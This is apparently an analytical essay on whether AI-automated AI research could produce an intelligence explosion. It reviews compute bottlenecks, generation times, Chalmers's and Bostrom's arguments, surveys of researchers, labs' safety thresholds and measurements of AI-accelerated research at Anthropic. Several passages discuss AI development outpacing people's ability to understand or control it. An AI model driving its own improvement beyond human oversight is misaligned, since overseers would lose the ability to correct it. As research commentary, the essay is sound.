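Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that if research labour and compute are complements and the stock of chips is fixed, the capability loop weakens towards zero as AI labour becomes plentiful. Progress could then keep accelerating only if self-feedback alone exceeded 1. But in that case a fixed number of human researchers could already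 have produced accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

The estimate of the elasticity comes from how laboratories reacted as computing power became cheaper relative to staff. If the relative price falls by 1% and a laboratory raises its computing power per employee by more than 1%, computing power and staff are substitutes. The data consist of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

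They got two conflicting estimates of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. When they counted computing power in ordinary units, they estimated 2.58, which makes chips and researchers strong substitutes. When they counted it in experiments the size of the largest current models, they estimated −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

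The answers differ because a unit of computing power got much cheaper, but models grew faster than prices fell, so a frontier-sized experiment got more expensive. Meanwhile, laboratories spent a growing share of their money on computing power. If computing power is the right unit, they seem to have been switching to the cheaper input, but if experiments are, they seem to have been paying more for something they couldn't do without.

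Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu point out that accounting for the size of training runs completely changes the ordinary version's result, which shouldn't happen if that version is correct. The ordinary estimate also fell to 0.89, just on the side of complements, when they calculated the price of computing power another way. But the version based on experiments has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

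One reply to the bottleneck objection is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a method halves the compute needed to train a model to a given standard, a laboratory can run twice as many such experiments on the same chips. Research could then accelerate even if chips and researchers are complements, because the number of experiments would rise along with the amount of AI labour.

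This works only if the laboratory can learn what it needs from models behind the frontier, and if algorithms improve as much for small runs as for large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic progress mostly helped large training runs. If that continued, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could invent better algorithms and still be unable to use them. They also suggest that it might not continue, because laboratories had little reason to look for methods suited to small runs while they were buying more chips every year, and might find such methods if they had to.

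AI researchers might also get more from each experiment. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts what happens at full size, a laboratory can run a thousand small tests with the computing power that one full-size test needs. Whitfill and Wu assume that the ability to predict large results from small tests stays constant. If AI became better at this than people, the improvement would have the same effect as more chips. Their data can't show whether that will happen, because they assume that people did all the research in the years the data covers.

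The best evidence would come from giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and both. Until someone collects such evidence, a shortage of chips remains a serious reason to doubt that acceleration would last, though it doesn't prove that it couldn't.

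### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

Self-sustaining acceleration needn't reach infinity in finite time. In many economic models, the rate of progress is proportional to a power of the current level, $A$, so that $\dot A = kA^r$. Any $r$ above 1 then gives singular growth, in which $A$ reaches infinity by a fixed date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result depends on the choice of formula. If instead $\dot A = kA\log A$, growth is always faster than exponential but never singular.

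The table shows how $A$ would develop under four rules if it started at 10 and reached 100 after one year.

| Speed of progress proportional to | After two years | After three years | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{A}$ | about 280 | about 560 | Slower than exponential |
| $A$ | 1,000 | 10,000 | Exponential |
| $A\log A$ | 10,000 | 100 million | Faster than exponential, not singular |
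| $A^2$ | – | – | Singular: infinite after about 13 months |

Progress might follow the rule with $A\log A$ if $A$ is the number of AI researchers in a laboratory and each becomes a little more productive as the others share their results. The laboratory would always meet the condition for acceleration, but $A$ would never reach infinity.

A measured elasticity above 1 is therefore limited evidence of singular growth, because it describes progress only over the measured range, and singular growth depends on what happens afterwards. Growth can later strengthen or weaken enough to change the outcome.

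These equations also treat each improvement as if it began to help immediately. In practice it has to go round the loop first, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Suppose the first round takes 12 months, the next six, then three, and so on. However many rounds there are, they all fit into 24 months:

$$12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + \dots = 24$$

If each round adds at least a fixed amount of capability, capability passes every finite level before the 24 months are over. Now suppose every round takes six months, so that only four fit into the same period. Even if each round squared the system's capability, a system that started at 10 would reach $10^{16}$ after four rounds, and its capability would still be finite after any number of years.

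Ord proves that growth in separate rounds is singular only if the lengths of the rounds (the generation times) add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an unlimited one. Larger gains per round can't compensate for rounds that shrink too slowly, even if their length approaches zero. For example, if the $n$th round takes $12/n$ months, the first five rounds take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months. The first hundred rounds last about five years and the first ten thousand nearly ten, and the total keeps growing without limit.

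Generation time, the time it takes to develop a new model, is different from the time between equal steps in capability. In the hypothetical laboratory at the start, those steps took 12 months, then nine, then seven, then five and a half. They could keep getting shorter even if every new model took six months to develop, because each model might advance capability by several steps. Progress would then accelerate, but capability couldn't become infinite in a finite time.

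Generation times probably can't approach zero. An agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to stop producing gains unless the slower parts improve too. He thinks progress may speed up while AI shortens each generation, settle into fast exponential growth once generations can't get any shorter, and then level off. If each generation doubled capability, cutting generation time from six months to one month would raise yearly growth from fourfold to about 4,000-fold. Growth would stay at that rate until some other limit took effect.

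Whether growth counts as faster than exponential can also depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the usual Elo rating, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Algorithmic efficiency avoids part of this problem because computing power has a natural unit. Other measures, such as METR's time horizon, can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Ord notes that an infinite horizon would mean only that the model does tasks of that kind with perfect reliability.

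Ord does not think any of this makes recursive self-improvement safe. Even if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a laboratory would make a decade of progress every year. Safety researchers, governments and the public would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

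## From self-improvement to an intelligence explosion

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the steps of the argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He argues that people will build human-level AI within centuries, that this will lead within decades to AI more intelligent than the cleverest person, and that within decades more, that AI will lead to superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Every step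 holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage or a decision to stop.

The early steps of the argument look much more plausible than they did in 2010, when Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at somewhat better than even and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. AI systems have since done original research in mathematics, such as the Navier–Stokes proof that *From AGI to ASI* mentions. So the dispute has moved to the last step, from AI somewhat better than people to AI far better than people. That step depends on four assumptions: machines will outdo people at designing machines, more intelligence will bring a proportionate gain in design ability, the process will repeat, and nothing will stop it early.

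### Outdoing human designers

Chalmers expects people to create AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction, the usual way of making human-level intelligence, isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain isn't either, because a more accurate simulation is no more intelligent than the original brain. Machine learning is extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and they have been doing both since he wrote.

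François Chollet, the AI researcher whose ARC puzzles appeared in the SEAL experiments, objects in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that the ability to design things depends on a body, an environment and above all a civilisation, as well as a brain. Civilisation supplies language, books, tools and colleagues, and a gifted child who grew up alone would invent very little. A machine with a better brain might therefore be no better at inventing things.

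Good defined his machine as one that surpasses any one person, but thousands of researchers designed today's AI systems, building on one another's results. A machine could outperform each of them individually and still achieve less than all of them together.

Chalmers answered an earlier version of the objection in a second paper called *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries. Francis Heylighen had stressed the role of the body in intelligence, and Chris Nunn had stressed the role of culture. Chalmers replied that if intelligence needs a body or a culture, engineers can give an AI a robotic body or surround it with other intelligent systems. His reply about culture is stronger now, because language models learn from a vast amount of human writing and agents already pass notes and code to one another.

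A laboratory can also run many copies of one model, but it isn't clear that the copies would amount to a research community. In an online discussion of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's (2025) *Rebooting the singularity*, a co-author imagined a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented researcher. Her copies would bring no new training or background, but a laboratory that hires more people instead soon runs out of candidates as good as Ava. A commenter replied that a company of Avas would share all her blind spots. The commenter probably has the better argument for current models, since copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas, as Salvaggio pointed out. Chollet's objection therefore raises the standard from outdoing the best researcher to outdoing the whole field, but it gives no reason to think that machines can't meet it.

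### Proportionate gains

Good's argument shows at most that each machine can design a better one. His conclusion that this would lead to an intelligence explosion depends on how much better each new machine is, which the argument doesn't show.

If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the newest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every system still designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

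To rule out the second case, Chalmers needs his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument already excludes such a series, because it counts a successor only if it beats its creator by at least a fixed margin. That is correct, but someone still has to show that such successors will keep appearing, and Chalmers accepts that critics can question this.

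His positive evidence is thin. He notes that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. But Turing worked when the field was new and its largest discoveries had not yet been made. The same difference in ability might produce much less in a mature field.

The thesis also depends on how intelligence is measured. If it holds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Chalmers therefore offers a version that doesn't refer to intelligence. It needs only a capacity $G$ that amplifies itself and another capacity $H$ that people care about and that rises with $G$. $G$ amplifies itself if systems with more $G$ are proportionately better at creating systems with $G$. For example, $G$ might be programming and $H$ scientific reasoning.

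This version is an improvement because it shows how an explosion could happen without improving all the abilities we care about. AI systems might keep getting better at writing programs that write programs, while their judgement about which research questions matter hardly improved. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. He suspects that enough capacities will rise together to make an explosion interesting, but considers the extent of the correlation an open question. He also doubts that happiness would rise with design ability, though the ability to create happy systems might.

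Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each extra point of model capability has raised research productivity by 9%, less than the 15% that acceleration would need. Their estimate is the closest thing to a measurement of proportionality.

### Repeating the process

Even a large gain from the first few generations might not last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow.

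He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15%. The chip industry kept doubling the capacity of its hardware every two years from 1971 to 2014, but each unit of research effort achieved an eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971.

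Thorstad also asks how long the growth has to last. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is fast but not an explosion. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Many quantities have grown like this for a while. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite in 2026. The population is a little more than eight billion as that year nears its end.

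The record of falling research productivity is the best evidence against an intelligence explosion, but it comes from fields such as wheat breeding, where research didn't produce more researchers. Better AI can do AI research. Thorstad's figures show how steep the decline in productivity might be, and whether AI can overcome it depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up further research.

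Kirk-Giannini and Davidson respond by distinguishing a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. This is a reasonable reply to Thorstad, who mainly argues against very fast growth sustained over many orders of magnitude. A short burst that took AI well past human ability and then levelled off would fit the population curve, and would still leave people dealing with systems far more capable than themselves.

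### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* puts the dispute over growth into a single ratio:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is optimisation power (the effort put into making the system more intelligent), and $R$ is recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Once the system does most of the work on itself, $O$ rises with $I$. If $O$ is proportional to $I$ and $R$ stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If $R$ also rises in proportion to $I$, the two cancel and intelligence grows by the same amount every year. Intelligence grows faster than exponentially only if $R$ falls or $O$ rises more than in proportion to $I$.

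Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low at the critical time. The main reason to expect this was "overhangs", unused stocks of hardware or content that a new system could quickly exploit. *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of the relevant chapter, includes the good objection that AI developers had probably already used up these stocks, which can be exploited only once. If so, the case for a fast takeoff depends on an enormous rise in optimisation power.

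The ratio clarifies what the two sides disagree about, but it can't resolve the dispute because nobody can observe recalcitrance directly. In practice, people calculate it by dividing effort by progress, so almost any history of AI fits the equation after the fact.

### What could stop it early

Ord points out that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to answer some questions about the world, and couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead. This is a strong objection to the idea that superintelligence would quickly cure every disease, but a weaker one to an explosion in AI research, where most experiments are training runs in data centres. AI researchers would instead run short of chips, and the evidence conflicts on whether that would stop them.

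Chip factories take years to build, so a software explosion on existing hardware might be quick and then stop. Ord lists several ceilings that progress could hit long before the limits of intelligence. The best possible neural network may be far worse than some design nobody has thought of. Some skills may depend on information that training data doesn't contain. Progress could also stall because of flaws in the system that started it. These ceilings give no reason to expect all intelligence explosions to end in the same place, at something close to perfect rationality, though people who discuss such explosions often assume they do.

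Chalmers considers whether AI could get stuck at a point where no small change is an improvement. He thinks this is unlikely, because intelligent systems can vary in so many ways that some small change will probably still help, and because a designer can go straight to a very different design without passing through the steps between. The self-editing experiments are weak evidence that AI could get stuck. SelfWrite's fifth generation gained nothing, although five generations with one kind of edit are a very small search.

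Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is motivation. People might decide not to build such systems, or governments might prevent it. The systems themselves might decline to create successors, because someone designed them to decline or because they saw that it wasn't in their interest. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point about this, they agreed that the United States wouldn't try to prevent an explosion, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. So the argument's conclusion is about what AI could do if nobody intervened, and isn't a forecast.

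### Is adaptivity necessary, or sufficient?

Neither Good nor Chalmers requires a machine that changes itself. A machine could design a better successor from scratch and remain exactly as it was. Adaptivity and self-sustaining acceleration can therefore come apart, and there are four combinations:

| | Progress doesn't sustain its own acceleration | Progress sustains its own acceleration |
|---|---|---|
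| **The learner is adaptive** | A child | A model that keeps improving how it learns, with each improvement bringing the next one sooner (no known example) |
| **The learner isn't adaptive** | A shop's recommender, retrained every night on a schedule | A laboratory whose frozen models build their successors, each faster than the last (hypothetical) |

Adaptivity isn't sufficient for an intelligence explosion, as human learning shows. When a child learns to read, she gets better at learning other things, and for a few years her progress may even seem to accelerate. But it then levels off, and her own children start from nearly the same place she did.

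AI progress could keep accelerating even if no model ever changed how it learns. A laboratory could fix each model's weights at release, as long as each model was enough better than the last at building a successor.

An AI laboratory as a whole is adaptive, since something in it must decide how to train each new model differently. This adaptivity is probably necessary for recursive self-improvement, because without it each new model would be a copy of the last. But AI laboratories have always been adaptive in this sense, so their adaptivity can't mark the onset of a different kind of technology.

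Adaptivity might still matter as a starting point. Chalmers notes that the path to superintelligence needn't begin at the human level. If a system far below human intelligence could improve itself, or design something better, repeating the process could produce superintelligence. He gives Schmidhuber's Gödel machine as a theoretical example, but says it isn't obvious that such systems will exist. Since then, people have built AI with strong general abilities and only slight control over its own learning, so starting far below human intelligence now looks like the less likely route.

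### Would continuous learning speed up the loop?

Adaptive models could also speed up an explosion by shortening the generation time. This is an inference from Ord's account of feedback loops, so it is less certain than his results.

Suppose a laboratory starts a large two-month training run every four months, and its agents make useful discoveries at a steady pace. A discovery that has to go into the weights waits two months on average for the next run to start, and another two for it to finish. A model that learned continuously could use the discovery on the day it was made. The generation time for that kind of improvement would drop from four months to perhaps a few hours, about as long as one round of SEAL took.

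The saving would be smaller than it looks. An agent with frozen weights can already write a discovery into its notes or its scaffold, so updating the weights would help only with things that notes can't convey. Somebody or something also has to check each update, and checking used most of the resources in the self-improvement methods that Zhang, Li and Wang compared. A model that updates itself every hour would need protection against forgetting. And a laboratory that runs thousands of copies would have to merge what they had learned, or the copies would diverge.

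More fundamentally, a better architecture or pretraining method usually requires training a new model from random weights, which continuous learning doesn't speed up. Continuous learning could make progress faster, but not infinitely fast, because it would probably add one more of the fast loops that Ord expects to stall unless the slower parts of the system also improve.

Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If models also improved between training runs, those two figures would leave out the fastest improvement loop.

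### What forecasters take as the onset

Early forecasts gave dates but were vague about what would count as the onset. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky, writing in 1996, predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Both dates have passed. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, expected human-level AI by 2030.

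Recent forecasters instead define milestones, most of which concern AI replacing human labour. The table gives five definitions that Cunningham collected from the AI Futures Project and Forethought, a research organisation that studies how AI could speed up its own development. Forethought's acronym ASARA stands for "AI systems for AI R&D automation".

| Milestone | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
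| Superhuman coder (AI 2027) | Any coding task that the best engineer at a leading company does, much faster and more cheaply |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI 2027) | The job of the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project, December 2025) | The same job 30 times faster and with 30 times as many agents, covering other top researchers' specialities too |
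| ASARA (Forethought, first definition) | Substitute for any research and development worker at a leading AI company who could work remotely |
| ASARA (Forethought, stricter definition) | Replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast |

These definitions differ more than their names suggest. Under the stricter definition of ASARA, a company with 1,000 researchers would have the equivalent of 900,000. Under the looser one, it might still have the equivalent of only 1,000, at lower cost. The definition of the superhuman AI researcher also became more demanding between April and December 2025, so a later date for it doesn't necessarily mean that the forecasters expected slower progress. The December wording on other researchers' specialities helps with the Ava problem because it requires a variety of experts, not just many copies of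 one.

None of the five mentions adaptivity, and a model with frozen weights could meet any of them. They also describe an ability rather than a rate of progress, so each forecaster needs a further argument that the ability will lead to self-sustaining acceleration. Forethought hypothesizes that ASARA would set off a runaway feedback loop. In the AI 2027 scenario, the loop does run away, and AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence during 2027.

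Some economists set a higher bar because they are interested in the whole economy. Charles Jones argues that "weak links" will slow the acceleration of growth until AI has automated the vast majority of them. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek think that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one by itself.

Sceptics tend to look for a break in the trend. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi argued that sixty years had passed without a case of sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. He wrote that AI had progressed smoothly and predictably, with no sign of self-acceleration, and that every attempt at self-improvement had levelled off after a cycle or two.

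The claim about levelling off was already too strong, since the Darwin Gödel Machine had kept improving over 80 rounds. One of his figures is also misleading. He notes that the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But no model can score above 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. His claim that people still set the goals and the limits of the search is better supported, and it remained true of the self-editing experiments a year later.

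A smooth curve can't rule out feedback, either, because feedback may at first be too weak to show up in benchmark scores.

### What AI researchers think

The people who build these systems are divided too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and the risks.

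Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. At least 11 must therefore have named automation as a top risk and also raised doubts about explosive growth. These views are compatible if the danger comes from speed in general. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, which could happen without growth towards infinity.

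Participants' opinions split mainly by where they worked. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw fundamental obstacles that would require new ideas. Each group had explanations for why it thought the other was wrong. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched earlier objections to AI progress turn out to be false. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises, and some participants noted that companies have investors to impress. A PhD student said that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion at a university risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". The divide may also partly reflect self-selection, since people who believe in fast progress tend to move to the companies.

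Eleven participants said computing power might hold AI back, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already generate ideas in any quantity. That fits the experiments on self-improvement, where the evaluator limited progress.

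The study is better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven accepted. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal recommendations and contacts from a training programme in AI safety, which may have favoured people who were already worried. One author alone developed the main coding of the answers, and the AI model Claude sorted participants into categories for some of the results.

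The interviewers' definition may also have made the answers harder to interpret. They defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth that at some point no longer needs human intervention. But capabilities can grow exponentially without the growth rate increasing, and progress can accelerate while people are still involved. Two participants could therefore agree that an explosion was likely but expect quite different things.

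The researchers also named milestones that would change their minds, and AI has since passed or approached some of them. A professor in China wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of code without an error. *From AGI to ASI* mentions that in 2026 AI helped translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. A researcher at a nonprofit wanted an AI system to train a model with 7 billion weights almost by itself, and the agents in *RSI Arena* came fairly close when they ran a model's post-training for six days. People still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

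One company researcher had warned that AI might reach any near-term threshold and that reaching it would turn out not to be a big deal. A forecaster in the study said good thresholds are hard to write because the more concrete a threshold is, the less it has to do with the explosion people are worried about.

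## What AI companies count as the onset, and what has been measured

AI companies' safety policies call for stronger precautions once AI plays a large enough part in building AI, so the companies have had to define "large enough", which is hard to do well.

### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic's threshold is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to the risks from its models. The version that took effect in July 2026 refers to "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the threshold's two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the doubling plausibly comes from AI automating the research, rather than from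 faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can make a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep that up for several months.

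Google DeepMind also has two levels in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. AI reaches the "acceleration" level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the "automation" level when it can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at about the same cost. According to FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached.

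| Threshold | What has to happen | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress runs at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Speed and its cause |
| OpenAI, High | Every researcher has the equivalent of a good engineer as an assistant | Ability |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation takes a fifth of the time | Ability or speed |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress runs substantially faster than before | Speed |
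| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can replace any team that improves AI, at similar cost | Autonomy |

A laboratory could pass some of these thresholds while remaining far from others. If people still made every important decision but AI did everything else very quickly, the laboratory could pass Anthropic's threshold and remain far from Google DeepMind's automation threshold. The reverse could happen if AI replaced a team without working any faster. Anthropic's speed threshold requires two years of progress in one year, OpenAI's requires five, and Google DeepMind's has no number. None of the companies' thresholds tests for adaptivity, and neither do the forecasters' milestones.

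Cotra's own milestones compare what people and AI contribute. The first is adequacy, when AI can barely manage without people. The second is parity, when losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people. The third is supremacy, when people contribute so little that losing them would hardly matter. These milestones need no historical baseline, whereas a company that claims its progress has doubled has to specify the earlier rate it is using for comparison. The drawback is that no company will test them by removing all its researchers.

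### What Anthropic reported in June

Most of the public data on automation comes from Anthropic's June essay. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of merged code before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic says many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by June.

The eightfold rise in code per engineer mostly happened within a few months. According to METR researcher Kwa (2026), output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI writing longer code for the same job probably doesn't explain much of the rise from 2.5 to 8 times, because AI was already writing most of the code when the figure was 2.5.

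On the fixed optimisation task, Claude's average speed-up reached about 52 times. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. People had set the goal and the correctness checks in advance, so Claude only had to rewrite the code, run it, time it and try again. This is a real part of research, and Claude is now far better at it than people are, but the task doesn't test whether Claude can decide what is worth optimising.

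Anthropic tried to measure that kind of judgement too. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of these, it found a moment when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Various Claude models were shown the session up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

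Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had chosen badly, so the result doesn't show that Claude now has better research judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Suppose a researcher and a model each pick a sensible next step 80% of the time, independently of each other. When the researcher goes wrong, the model will still be right 80% of the time, so on those moments it will look far better than the researcher. A model with worse judgement overall could therefore score 64% on such moments. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison.

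The judge also could only estimate whether the model's choice would have gone better than the researcher's, because it had the result of the researcher's choice but nobody had carried out the model's.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because the selection affected both models. But the rise is about 17 more wins out of 129, and with so few cases, chance could explain a good part of it.

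### From lines of code to the speed of research

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Kwa starts with a standard economic formula for output that depends on two kinds of work:

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

Here $M$ is the increase in code, $\beta$ is the share of a researcher's time spent coding before AI, and $U$ is how many times more research each person gets done. The formula assumes that AI helps only with coding. If coding took half of a researcher's time, then $U$ is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

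The answer barely changes if coding and other research work can replace each other more or less easily than the formula assumes. If they can't replace each other at all, every experiment needs a fixed amount of each. Even instant coding would then free only the half of the day researchers had spent on it, so they could at most double their code. But they produced eight times as much. If they spend their time sensibly, extra code must therefore be of some use without a matching amount of other work.

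Some of the code people write with AI may not be needed. Kwa says people at METR now generate a lot of code they wouldn't have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project. Writing code with AI is also fun, so people may write more than the research needs. In an early-2025 trial by METR, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is about 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, Kwa's estimate of the gain falls to a factor of around 2. He settles on about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and notes that others at METR disagree.

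Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure when the company surveyed 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. Their median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one interpretation of the claim, in which Anthropic would have to be indifferent between having its AI and having staff who got four hours of work done in every hour, including in meetings. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

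Self-reports are hard to trust. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The trial tested much weaker models than today's, but nobody has a good replacement, partly because developers have become unwilling to work without AI. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found that respondents reported a median speed gain of 3x, but a median gain of only 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. The gain in value matters more here, because people can speed up a lot of work that isn't worth much.

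A laboratory's research speeds up less than its researchers do, because experiments also need chips. Kwa uses a rule proposed by Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research rises with researchers' speed to the power 0.55. If researchers become 2.8 times as fast, research becomes about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its pace would require researchers to become about 3.5 times as fast. This explains how Anthropic could report eight times as much code and still write, in the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview (the document published with a model that describes its tests), that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its progress.

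### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Early in 2026, Anthropic had much weaker evidence for its judgements about automated research. Its February Risk Report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but mostly because of other evidence. It thought the survey was too small and coarse to show much, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

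Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

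The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on which models METR counts. Including Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Those models also make it much harder to believe that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone could argue this from the released models alone.

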